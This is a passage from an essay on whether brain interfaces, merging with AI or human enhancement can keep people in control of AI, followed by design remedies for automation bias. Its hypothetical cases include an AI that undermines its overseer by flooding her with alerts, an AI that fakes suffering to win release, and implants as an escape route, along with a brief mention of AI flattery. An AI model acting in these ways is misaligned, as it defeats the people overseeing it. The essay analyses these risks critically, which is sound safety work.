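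Faster operators don't necessarily provide better oversight, though. Suppose an AI system proposes 120 targets an hour, giving an operator 30 seconds for each. She spends 2 seconds reading the proposal, 27 checking it and 1 pressing a button. A brain interface then lets her approve a target in a tenth of a second. Her commander concludes that she can handle more and raises the number to 600 an hour, or one every 6 seconds:

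Before: 30 − 2 − 1 = 27 seconds to check

After: 6 − 2 − 0.1 = 3.9 seconds to check

A human still approves every target, but she has about a seventh of the time to find a reason not to. The interface lets her respond faster but doesn't help her judge the evidence any faster. An enhancement that let her understand the evidence seven times as fast would preserve real oversight, but the devices in current trials mostly help people issue commands. Keeping the old pace would also solve the problem, unless an enemy could gain a decisive advantage by moving faster without checking its targets. Opposing armies may therefore face much the same choice as Ana and Ben.

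Suppressing a soldier's fear might help her think clearly under fire, but it might also remove the hesitation that would have made her question an order. A device that made soldiers less likely to refuse orders would be especially valuable to a dictator.

### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argues that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators are vulnerable because they can't see what people secretly think. A general can praise the leader in public while planning a coup. A BCI that read attitudes could expose him before he told anyone. A BCI that could also alter brain activity could make him feel loyal, or cause him pain whenever he thought of rebelling. The state might not have to collect the recordings itself. In a journal version of the argument, Rafferty (2021) notes that companies would have commercial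 reasons to gather them and that governments could then demand them.

If rebellion became impossible and nuclear weapons deterred invasion, a free country could still become a dictatorship, but it could never change back. In a hypothetical world where 1% of free countries became dictatorships each year and 2% of dictatorships became free, about two-thirds of countries would be free in the long run. If the first rate stayed the same but no dictatorship ever ended, only about 5% of the countries that were free at the start would still be free after 300 years.

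Rafferty estimates the risk over the next century by multiplying five probabilities: that the technology is developed and becomes widespread (70%), that some country uses it to control its people (30%), that such regimes spread worldwide (5%), that they reach everyone (90%), and that they last indefinitely (90%).

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0085

Rafferty rounds this 0.85% to 1% and calls it a conservative lower bound, but has only moderate confidence that it is right to within a factor of ten. The result is very sensitive to the guessed probabilities. Changing the first and last to 10% lowers it to about 0.014%, or one in 7,400.

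There are good reasons to choose lower figures. The argument depends on cheap devices that can both read and alter complex thoughts in most of a population. Today's implants mainly decode intended movements, and Neuralink has implanted its device in only a few dozen people. One reader of the post objected that each brain probably represents complex ideas in its own way, so a decoder for political opinions might need separate training for each citizen. Neuralink has moved a decoder from one person to another with little retraining, but that decoder was for cursor control, which brains may represent much more similarly than opinions of a government.

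Other readers doubted that such a regime would last. Dictators die, and their successors may want something different. Somebody also has to run the devices, and if the ruling elite keep their own minds free, they can still plot against one another. Citizens might learn to think about rebellion in ways the device didn't recognise. In the invented example, even if only 0.1% of dictatorships became free each year, about 9% of countries would be free in the long run. Free countries might also use accurate mind-reading to protect themselves, for instance to check that foreign leaders meant to keep a treaty.

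These objections make a permanent worldwide dictatorship look unlikely this century, but a dictator could benefit from much cruder devices. A pupil may behave differently because she believes her headband reveals her thoughts, whether or not it does. Citizens who believed the same of a state-issued headset might stop confiding in one another, and police who didn't care about false accusations could act on the headset's readings even if they were wrong.

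## Would merging with AI or raising human intelligence keep people in control?

Musk and Altman have argued for connecting brains to AI because they think it may be humanity's best chance of not losing control to machines. Today's implants have a much narrower purpose, such as helping a patient move a cursor again. Rafferty fears what a dictator could do with a device that reads and alters thoughts.

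### The case for merging

Tim Urban interviewed Musk for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). Musk expects AI to surpass human intelligence by a wide margin and doubts that anyone can stop people from building it. He divides the brain into two layers. The limbic system produces drives and emotions, and the cortex does most of the reasoning. A brain interface would add a "tertiary layer" that connects each person to their own AI. When the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it themselves.

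Musk thinks merging with AI would make people safer. People typing on a phone with two thumbs convey information so slowly, he argues, that a fast AI would carry on without them, and he thinks AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them. He also wants to spread power widely. If billions of people had an AI extension, no single person or company could easily dominate the rest, just as Superman would be less of a threat if everyone came from Krypton. If people don't merge with AI, Musk expects them to become something like house cats, which he says would be one of the better outcomes.

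In a 2017 blog post, also called *The Merge*, Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so he would rather have "one team". The alternative he describes is for humans to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He uses the word "merge" loosely. It could involve electrodes, or everyone could become close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media determines how they feel.

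That last example weakens Altman's argument. He wrote in the same post that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do, and that he had become addicted to the internet. If this was an early stage of the merge, a closer connection to software had left him with less control over his life. A later stage might be better designed, but any improvement would then come from the design rather than from merging.

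In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 the world would change too fast for people to follow unless they enhanced their intelligence with AI. He expected the non-biological part of the resulting minds to be a billion times greater than the biological part.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favors merging because he distrusts the alternatives. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that an international body with a monopoly on superhuman AI would amount to a minimal world government, and that people don't trust anyone with that much power. In all nine of his small Twitter polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group have it first. He would rather keep people closely involved in what AI does. According to FXStreet (2023), he thinks brain interfaces could cut exchanges between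 people and machines from seconds to milliseconds and so preserve some human "meaningful agency." Someone who takes part throughout can correct a plan before it goes far wrong, instead of seeing only the finished result, when it may be too late.

These writers use "merging" to mean three different things: a faster connection between a person and an AI that remain separate, an AI system with human judgment built in as one of its components, or a single mind that is part brain and part software, as in Musk's tertiary layer. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav collects arguments for and against all three, and complains that nobody has publicly explained how a merge would make AI safe. niplav is a pseudonymous writer who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, so readers have to judge the arguments on their merits.

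### A faster connection

A faster connection would be useful. When OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, it argued that technology becomes more powerful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. But niplav points out that someone at a keyboard can probably do everything that someone with an implant can, including rating an AI's answers and examining how it works, only more slowly. Researchers who don't know how to make an AI safe using a keyboard won't find out by using an implant instead.

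The extra speed may not last either. If an implant makes a person twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. More generally, suppose an enhancement multiplies an overseer's speed by *k*, and the difficulty of her job doubles every *T* months. The advantage then lasts for

*t* = *T* × log₂(*k*)

AI has recently been improving fast enough to make *t* short. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. That falls between METR's two earlier estimates. If supervision became harder at the same rate, so that *T* is 4, these advantages would last as follows:

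| Speed-up | Doublings needed to cancel it | Time until it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 months |

Urban raised a similar worry with Musk, noting that computers would still think vastly faster than people with implants. Musk replied that increasing bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help, although it wouldn't solve every problem. On these assumptions, even a thousandfold gain would give people little more than three extra years.

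A thousandfold gain in bandwidth also wouldn't make anyone a thousand times faster at oversight. Suppose a pharmacist who checks an AI's proposed doses spends 20% of her time reading the screen and typing, and 80% thinking. If the implant made the reading and typing instant, each dose would still take her 80% as long, so she would work 1.25 times as fast. With a four-month doubling time, that advantage would be gone in less than six weeks. Only a device that helped her think faster could do much better.

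Task length is an imperfect measure of how hard an AI is to supervise, though. It records how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, but checking the result can take much more or much less time. A mathematician might need a month to find a proof that a colleague can check in an afternoon. A programmer might need one minute to change a line in a hospital's dosing software and a week to make sure it's safe. An AI that handles longer tasks may also make fewer mistakes on short ones, which would make it easier to supervise. But one that had learned to hide its mistakes would be much harder to supervise, even if its task length hadn't changed. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best systems reached in early 2026. The table is therefore a poor forecast, but it does illustrate how little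 a fixed advantage helps against anything that keeps doubling.

The pharmacist might keep up indefinitely if her implant connected her to a second AI that checked the first and improved just as quickly. This would be amplified oversight, which she could also get through an ordinary screen. Nearly all the benefit would come from the second AI, and the implant would add only its fixed gain in speed.

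Musk's plan also depends on which technology arrives first. He told Urban that people shouldn't develop superintelligence too far before a merged interface is possible, and in 2017 he estimated that healthy people could use such an interface in eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said this would not happen. Musk's estimate meant 2025 to 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its device on patients.

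### Human judgment inside the machine

A person who is part of an AI system might be harder to leave behind than one who only talks to it. niplav describes several ways to make a person part of such a system. Maya, a hypothetical engineer, is connected to an AI that runs a city's water supply.

- **Values:** The AI shows her possible outcomes, such as lower bills or fuller reservoirs, and reads from her brain how desirable she finds each one. It then pursues the outcomes she rates highest.
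- **Planning:** Maya decides what the city will need over the next 20 years, and the AI runs the pumps from day to day. The AI never makes long-term plans, which niplav suggests may be the part of its thinking most likely to go wrong.
- **Override:** The AI makes all the decisions, but Maya can replace any of them.

All three give Maya real influence at first. While the AI is worse than her at most of the work, the system performs better with her in it. Once the AI overtakes her, the system has to wait for her and put the AI's increasingly unfamiliar ideas into terms she can understand. Suppose the AI takes a hundredth of a second to make each decision and Maya takes two seconds to approve it. Together they make about 30 decisions a minute, while the AI alone could make 6,000. Even if an implant let her respond in a fifth of a second, they would make only about 290.

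A city may accept running its reservoirs at Maya's pace, but a trading firm or an army would face much more pressure to remove her. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure in institutions that compete with one another. Maya could limit herself to the most important decisions, but someone would have to choose them, and if the AI did, she would be trusting the system she was supposed to control.

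A misaligned AI would have its own reason to get rid of her. Suppose the water system's only goal is to cut costs, and Maya keeps cancelling its cheapest plans because they would leave poor districts without water in August. The system would achieve more of its goal if she stopped, so it might flood her with trivial alerts until she approved everything, or learn which descriptions she never questions and use those. This incentive doesn't depend on hostility toward her, and it would arise with almost any other goal that she sometimes obstructed.

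This objection assumes an AI that single-mindedly maximises something, as niplav acknowledges. A different kind of AI might leave Maya's override alone, but researchers would first have to work out how to build it. If they succeeded, people would be safe because of the AI's design, so Maya could use an ordinary switch.

Reading Maya's values from her brain creates another problem if the device can also write to her brain. The AI is supposed to find outcomes that she rates highly, and it could do so most easily by changing what she likes. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the general danger that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might modify their brains so that they want whatever is easiest to provide.

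The more promising use of brain data is to train AI, which doesn't require Maya to be part of the system. Developers already train AI on people's ratings, but these carry very little information. If someone gives an answer seven out of ten, the developer can't tell whether she found it helpful or merely funny. Brain recordings might distinguish amusement from approval, or reveal a moment of disgust that she wouldn't think to report. This extra detail could help an AI learn what people value, and collecting it would require only read access to the brain, perhaps through a headset.

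Someone would still have to establish which signals correspond to which reactions, and niplav cites research suggesting that the brain may not store values in any one place. A reaction is also different from a considered judgment. Nora, who was deciding about her father's care, might feel relief at the thought of a care home and still conclude that it would be wrong to send him there. Recordings could therefore add to what people say about their values but shouldn't replace it. They also wouldn't merge people with AI, since the volunteers could take off their headsets.

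### A path into the brain

Many plans for handling a dangerous AI involve keeping it on a computer with little access to the outside world. A brain implant with write access would connect the AI to a person who can leave the building. niplav notes that people evolved some defences against manipulation through speech because they have always had to deal with liars, but they evolved none against direct attacks on their neurons. Restricting the implant to a small region of the brain might not be enough, because brain regions aren't neatly separated, and it would also make the implant less useful.

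In Wait But Why, Urban imagines a hacker who changes how someone votes without her ever finding out, and he calls the passage the scariest paragraph in his article. He expects a large "brain security" industry to protect people, and argues that new technology nearly always helps more people than it harms. But computer security works partly because owners can notice a break-in, wipe the machine and start again. Someone whose brain had been hacked would have to use that same brain to notice the problem.

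A read-only link would remove this route, as niplav accepts. It would also rule out most of what Musk wants, because the AI would have to communicate by screen or speech instead of putting thoughts directly into people's heads. The AI could still manipulate people through a screen. niplav suggests that it might alter its own inner workings so that a researcher who inspected them would see false evidence that it was suffering, and might decide to release it. Because the link would let the AI read the researcher's brain activity, it could also see which of its appeals were working.

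An implant could instead make its owner harder to manipulate. It might detect that her fear rises whenever an AI mentions a deadline, and alert her before she agrees to anything. People can learn some of this self-awareness through meditation, but strong emotions tend to overwhelm it when they need it most. An implant that kept working under stress would help her oversee the AI, as long as it was independent of that AI. Current devices are far from being able to do this.

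### Becoming a single mind

If a person and an AI were one mind, there would be no separate AI to rebel. This is hard to imagine. Urban kept picturing a voice in his head until one night the idea "suddenly clicked" and he felt that the AI would be him. The next day, he lost that understanding when he tried to explain it to a friend.

People could feel like one mind with an AI without being in control of it. In the muscle stimulation experiments, people claimed to have made movements that a machine had caused. Musk expects a disagreement with the AI to feel like an internal debate, which would be a serious defect in an overseer. If the AI's mistake feels to the pharmacist like her own hunch, she has less reason to check it than if she had read it on a screen. The AI's advice would be no better if the AI counted as part of her, as it might under the extended mind thesis.

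Her own part of the merged mind could also become insignificant. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that computers could have so much more processing power than brains that a hybrid would barely differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil has similarly conceded that a direct connection would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades. The period may be even shorter. If the two parts began as equals and the artificial part doubled every four months, it would reach Kurzweil's ratio of a billion to one after 30 doublings, or ten years.

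An AI could have most of the processing power without being in charge, however, just as a ship's engines supply nearly all the force that moves it while the captain decides where it goes. Musk similarly says the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex handles far more complex thought, yet people use much of their intelligence to get food, sex and comfort, which is roughly what the limbic system drives them to seek.

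niplav doubts the comparison because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent agent than the cortex with different goals, and a misaligned AI would be exactly that. The two parts of the brain also evolved together, and neither can survive without the other. Even so, the cortex doesn't always serve the older layer. People who want to lose weight take drugs that suppress their appetite, so the cleverer part of the mind sometimes changes what the other part wants. If an AI layer did the same to its owner, she might stop wanting the things that had got in its way.

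How much a person's values changed would probably depend on what she was connected to. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that someone who gradually added artificial brain tissue, built on the same principles as her own, might stay roughly human and keep her original values. Connecting to a very different kind of program could give her what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". Today's AI systems work quite differently from brains, so connecting to one seems closer to the riskier option.

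Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over their skills to unconscious modules one at a time until they no longer experienced anything. If the modules made them more productive, these people would outcompete anyone who refused. Sotala and Yampolskiy still list merging among the more promising medium-term responses to the risks of AGI. They are most hopeful about mind uploading (copying the information in a brain into a computer), because the biological part of a hybrid mind would limit its speed.

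### When the AI is already aligned

These objections leave supporters of merging with a dilemma. Connecting a brain to a misaligned AI is dangerous, and people don't need to merge with an aligned AI to be safe from it. If the purpose of merging is to keep people safe from AI, researchers would have to make the AI safe first.

An AI could be trustworthy enough to connect to a brain under strict limits but not trustworthy enough to be left alone. At that stage, closer human involvement might help researchers finish making it trustworthy. But they would need some way to know that the AI had reached that stage, which is itself a difficult oversight problem.

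Merging makes more sense as a response to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could happen without any AI rebelling. An aligned AI might look after people very well and still leave them with nothing important to decide. Buterin seems most worried about this outcome. According to ForkLog, he wants a future in which people are more than "household animals", and he sees brain interfaces as the first step towards it. Even if the AI were already safe, merging would be a way to share in its power.

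Merged people would still have to be worth including, which is the same problem as Maya's two seconds. They might keep their influence if the law reserved certain decisions for them, but that influence would come from the law, and they could exercise it without an implant. Musk's hope that widespread merging would balance power is also uncertain. In an interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that whoever first found an important improvement, even by a short lead, could use it to find the next ones before anyone else and then take over everything.

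### Would the person survive?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that even a merger that worked as planned might not preserve the people who chose it. Many transhumanists, including Kurzweil, think of a person as a pattern of information, such as memories and ways of thinking. On this view, a person could survive as software, or with most of their brain replaced, as long as the pattern continued.

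Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern. If a woman deletes her unhappy memories, multiplies her intelligence and adds several new senses, her new mind may have little in common with the old one. Schneider thinks supporters of the pattern view have no good way to decide how much can change before she is gone. The view also has trouble with copying, because a computer that can run her pattern once can run it twice, and two separate people can't both be her. Schneider also warns that nobody knows whether microchips could support consciousness, so using them to replace the parts of the brain that support it might end a person's experience without changing her behaviour.

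One reply is that ordinary people also change enormously. A woman of 60 shares few memories, beliefs or abilities with the child she was at four, and we don't usually say that the child has died. Gradual enhancement might be similar. But growing up is familiar, and we know that people are conscious at the end of it. Schneider advises humility about questions that philosophers haven't settled, which seems right for a decision that nobody could reverse.

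Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and argues that the outcome Altman considers good would mean "the complete disappearance of humanity". This may be true if humanity means a biological species in its present form. Altman would presumably answer that humans had changed into something else, much as transhumanists say of posthumans generally. Neither description helps a person decide whether she would still exist afterwards.

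The objection matters more for autonomy than for safety. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that uploads could help protect the world from dangerous AI even if they were unconscious or were different people from the originals. That is true, but if Kurzweil's successor governs itself well and is not Kurzweil, then Kurzweil has not kept control.

### Enhancement as a way to understand algorithms

People could also use enhancement to supervise the more ordinary software that governments already rely on. Danaher considers this in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government in which algorithms gather the information and make or shape the decisions. Suppose a city uses a program to choose which families its social workers investigate for neglect. The program may be more accurate than the officials it replaced, but if nobody can understand how it chooses, parents can't challenge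 it and voters can't tell whether it is fair. Danaher argues that even accurate public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in them.

Resisting such systems would mean giving up their benefits, so Danaher looks for ways to live with them. These include enhancing people's ability to understand, having humans review the algorithms, and giving citizens algorithms of their own. He is pessimistic that any of these would work, at least without sacrificing other things people value in public decisions.

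Enhancement would have to be both powerful and widely shared to meet Danaher's concern. niplav suggests that an implant might let someone hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of 7, but this would hardly help them follow a model with billions of parameters. If a stronger enhancement did make such models understandable, but only 500 officials had it, everyone else would have to take their word for what the models were doing. This would be a new form of rule by experts, and Danaher modelled his argument on an objection to such rule.

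Some of the difficulty also has nothing to do with human limits. If a company refuses to show anyone its code, a court order would help the parents more than a better memory would.

### Raising human intelligence first

Yudkowsky instead wants the world to stop developing superhuman AI, make some people much more intelligent, chiefly by biological means, and let them work out how to align it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international halt. Yudkowsky adds enhancement because he doesn't expect today's researchers to solve alignment with a clever theory if simply given more time.

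Yudkowsky's plan depends on halting AI development, because enhancement could otherwise speed up AI development as much as alignment research. Suppose that alignment would take 30 years of research at the present pace and superhuman AI would take 15. If an enhancement doubled everyone's speed, alignment would take 15 years and superhuman AI 7.5, so the solution would still arrive too late. niplav raises this problem for brain interfaces, since the people building more powerful AI would buy them too. With a halt, the constant-factor argument doesn't apply either, because the researchers wouldn't have to keep up with advancing AI. A modest, permanent gain in intelligence could be enough if the alignment problem didn't change while they worked on it.

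Some critics see little difference between raising human intelligence and the AI companies' hope of using AI to do alignment research, since both rely on a smarter mind to solve the problem. Supporters reply that a smarter human starts with human motives, while an AI that gives helpful answers may have nothing like human kindness. They therefore think it is easier to enhance a well-meaning person than to give an intelligent machine good motives.

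### Is there enough time?

The most developed biological method is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF choose among their embryos based on genetic tests. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most about 11.5 IQ points, assuming the tests could predict intelligence as well as genes allow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selection with the tests then available would add only about 2.5 points. Repeating the selection over several generations of lab-grown eggs and sperm might add far more, but nobody has done this in humans, and the resulting children would still need years to grow up.

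Musk told Urban that he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics because a person takes 20 years to become an adult, and "we just don't have that amount of time." A child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to do useful research before about 2050. Gene editing in adults could shorten the wait, but nobody has yet shown that it would raise intelligence. So the biological plan depends on every country able to build advanced AI observing a decades-long halt.

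Uploading could speed up the work instead. A team of uploaded researchers running at 100 times normal speed could do 30 years of research in under four months. Sotala and Yampolskiy see this as an advantage but doubt that uploading will come before AGI, since it may require copying the brain's fine details. They cite Yudkowsky's analogy that it was much easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers. But someone who doesn't understand architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one.

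### Intelligence, wisdom and values

Most of the people now building potentially dangerous AI are already very intelligent. niplav takes this as a sign that they lack something else, which might be called wisdom, and expects little benefit from enhancements that don't increase it. The example of John von Neumann gives this view some support. He helped invent game theory and the modern computer and was one of the quickest thinkers of the twentieth century, yet he favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

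niplav also considers the opposite view, that wisdom isn't a separate trait and people mainly need to encounter the right arguments and have time to examine them. In that case greater intelligence would help, because people could evaluate more arguments more quickly. Yudkowsky's early change of mind about building superhuman AI fits either view. It might show that intelligent people can correct a dangerous mistake, or that they can be confidently wrong for years first. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest combining cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, but that would bring back Levin's worry about whether anyone could be allowed to refuse.

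A child who gained ten IQ points from embryo selection would probably keep human values as well as any other child, because she would have ordinary emotions, grow up in a family, and be no cleverer than many people alive today. The values of someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived are harder to predict. niplav worries that such people might become "drunk with power", or might discover that the world doesn't fit the concepts their values depend on. For example, someone who believed deeply in souls might not know what to care about if she became certain that there were none.

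Enhanced humans would at least be easier to restrain than a misaligned AI. They would take 20 years to grow up, which would give others time to get to know them. They would also sleep, age and probably disagree with one another, and they could not copy themselves. Uploaded people would lose most of these limits. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, expects employers to copy the uploads who work hardest and agree to be copied. Uploads who objected would leave fewer copies, so after enough rounds of copying, most of the population might not mind being deleted either, as long as another copy remained.

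## Which remedies have been proposed, and do they work?

Most proposed remedies change what the AI does, how often people work without it, or what the law allows, rather than changing people's brains or bodies. A hospital could try some of them next week, while others would need an international treaty.

### Giving the AI a separate job

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) want designers to start by deciding which work to give the person and which to give the AI, mainly to protect the person's competence. Like Bainbridge, they worry that someone who only corrects a machine gets little practice and stops paying attention. They cite a study in which consultants did 23% worse at solving problems when a chatbot wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves.

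Some researchers prefer arrangements in which the person still does a whole task. In a Swedish breast-screening study they describe, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient had further assessment. The clinics saved a good deal of work and found more cancers.

To see why this can work, suppose the radiologist and the AI each catch 80% of cancers, each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and make unrelated mistakes.

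Cancers caught by at least one: 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

Healthy patients flagged by at least one: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The real gain would be smaller, because faint tumours are hard for both the radiologist and the AI to detect, and false alarms nearly double. But the radiologist's judgment stays independent, because she never sees the AI's assessment before giving her own. She also reads every scan unaided, which should preserve her skill, although the study measured only cancer detection.

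People who work independently lose much of the time AI could save them. An insurance examiner who decides every claim herself can't go from 20 claims a day to 100. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that some work can't be divided this way, such as programming with a chatbot that edits the same code.

The employer's rules matter as much as the division of labour. NarxCare, an American system, estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. A doctor may therefore follow the software even when they can clearly see that it is wrong.

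### Warnings that the advice may be wrong

Buijsman and colleagues propose adding "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt an AI system's output. They are needed because AI systems seldom give clear signs of failure, whereas a radiologist knows that a scan will blur if the patient breathes at the wrong moment and can see it happening. Software could warn a doctor that her patient is unlike the patients in the AI's training data. It could also point to another explanation for the output. For example, NarxCare counts painkillers that people bought for their pets, so a note that a vet wrote the prescription could clear an innocent patient.

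Buijsman and colleagues say that evidence for defeaters is still lacking, and related experiments aren't encouraging. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, low confidence scores didn't stop people from accepting wrong verdicts. Unlike a vet's prescription, a score of 58% gives a reviewer nothing to investigate, so warnings with specific reasons might work better, but they still need to be tested.

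Warnings also have to be reliable enough for people to keep reading them. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. The software flags 16 of the wrong ones, but also flags 5% of the 980 correct ones, or 49, so about three-quarters of its warnings are false.

Share of warnings that are justified: 16 / (16 + 49) = 25%

Three out of four warnings waste her time, so she may start clicking past them. She may also relax when no warning appears, even though 4 of the 935 unflagged doses are wrong.

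### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy for automation bias, called a cognitive forcing function, interrupts people before they can accept the AI's answer. In the simplest version, users have to commit to their own answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. Some workers saw its advice at once. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The results below are for choosing the ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined.

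| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance substantially, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The reduction in overreliance for the complete decision, including the replacement, was too small to distinguish from chance.

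Overall accuracy hardly changed either. The AI's suggestions were wrong in a quarter of cases, so a gain of 19 percentage points in those cases should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. It rose by 1, which implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. This could still be worthwhile for an overseer, whose job is to catch the mistakes, but an employer who looks only at overall accuracy will see little benefit.

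Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three versions, so the study can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

Experts may respond differently from online workers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. To the researchers' surprise, these radiologists took no longer overall than those who saw the AI's diagnosis immediately. However, they found the AI less useful, rarely changed their minds, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they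 disagreed with it. Answering first can therefore help people judge independently, but it can also make them less willing to reconsider.

Under time pressure, it matters more whether AI advice appears before or after a person answers. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure relied too much on advice that appeared before they had answered, though it sped them up more than the other arrangements did. An emergency room might reasonably accept the risk of overreliance for easy cases, but it would need some way to recognise the hard ones.

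Chatbots now often propose a plan before they start work, which gives designers another place to interrupt users. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks and asked some of them questions about the AI's plan. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful. A company that chose between the designs by customer satisfaction could easily pick the less effective one.

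Forcing people to think does not always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs that forced people to think failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. People who dislike effortful thinking benefited least. A hospital that adopts a think-first interface should therefore check whether its own staff catch more errors.

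### Pausing to reflect on values

Thinking first can protect a judgment about a tumour, but a person's values may change over months without any single decision she could have checked. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values can't be authentic unless the person is able to notice it. They point to the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which a writing assistant argued for one side of a debate. Only 10% of people noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% did when it didn't.

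Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", a deliberate interruption meant to get people to reflect. Before Nora sends an email about her father, for example, the software could show her which phrases it had added and ask whether she agreed with them. This draws on the Socratic adviser, but it can be as brief as a single question. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish whether it works.

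Studies of reflection in other decisions give mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that reflective questions encouraged people to question the AI's reasoning, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Neither study tested whether people noticed a change in their values.

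Buijsman and colleagues also propose that AI adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the mostly Western values of today's leading systems. This could help a user in Nairobi whose chatbot assumes American ideas about family duty. But an AI that adapts too readily may flatter people, as Claude sometimes did in Anthropic's study.

### Practising without the AI

To prevent deskilling, especially among trainees, Buijsman and colleagues propose that people who work alongside AI should regularly do the whole task without it, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

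The aviation industry has had decades to learn how automation affects skill. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

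But hand-flying may not preserve the skills that matter most. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Those who followed the flight in their minds while the automation flew tended to retain these skills better.

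To keep her judgment, a doctor probably needs to practise more than the physical parts of her job. She also needs to keep forming her own view while the AI is on, and a think-first interface could encourage that.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection fell even though they still worked without AI on some days, so practice may need to be more demanding than an ordinary day with the AI switched off. Pilots in a simulator face failures that an instructor has chosen, and they find out afterwards what they missed. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out. Buijsman and colleagues know of no experiment showing that practice designed for AI failures helps people detect them.

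### Testing people with planted errors

Employers can also test overseers during ordinary work. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether she spotted them. An insurer could plant wrong decisions among those its AI proposes on claims. If the examiner approved one, the insurer would remove it before it reached a customer.

Planted errors give a direct estimate of *c*, the share of wrong proposals that the examiner catches. If she catches 20 out of 25, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of

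1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) ≈ 0.16

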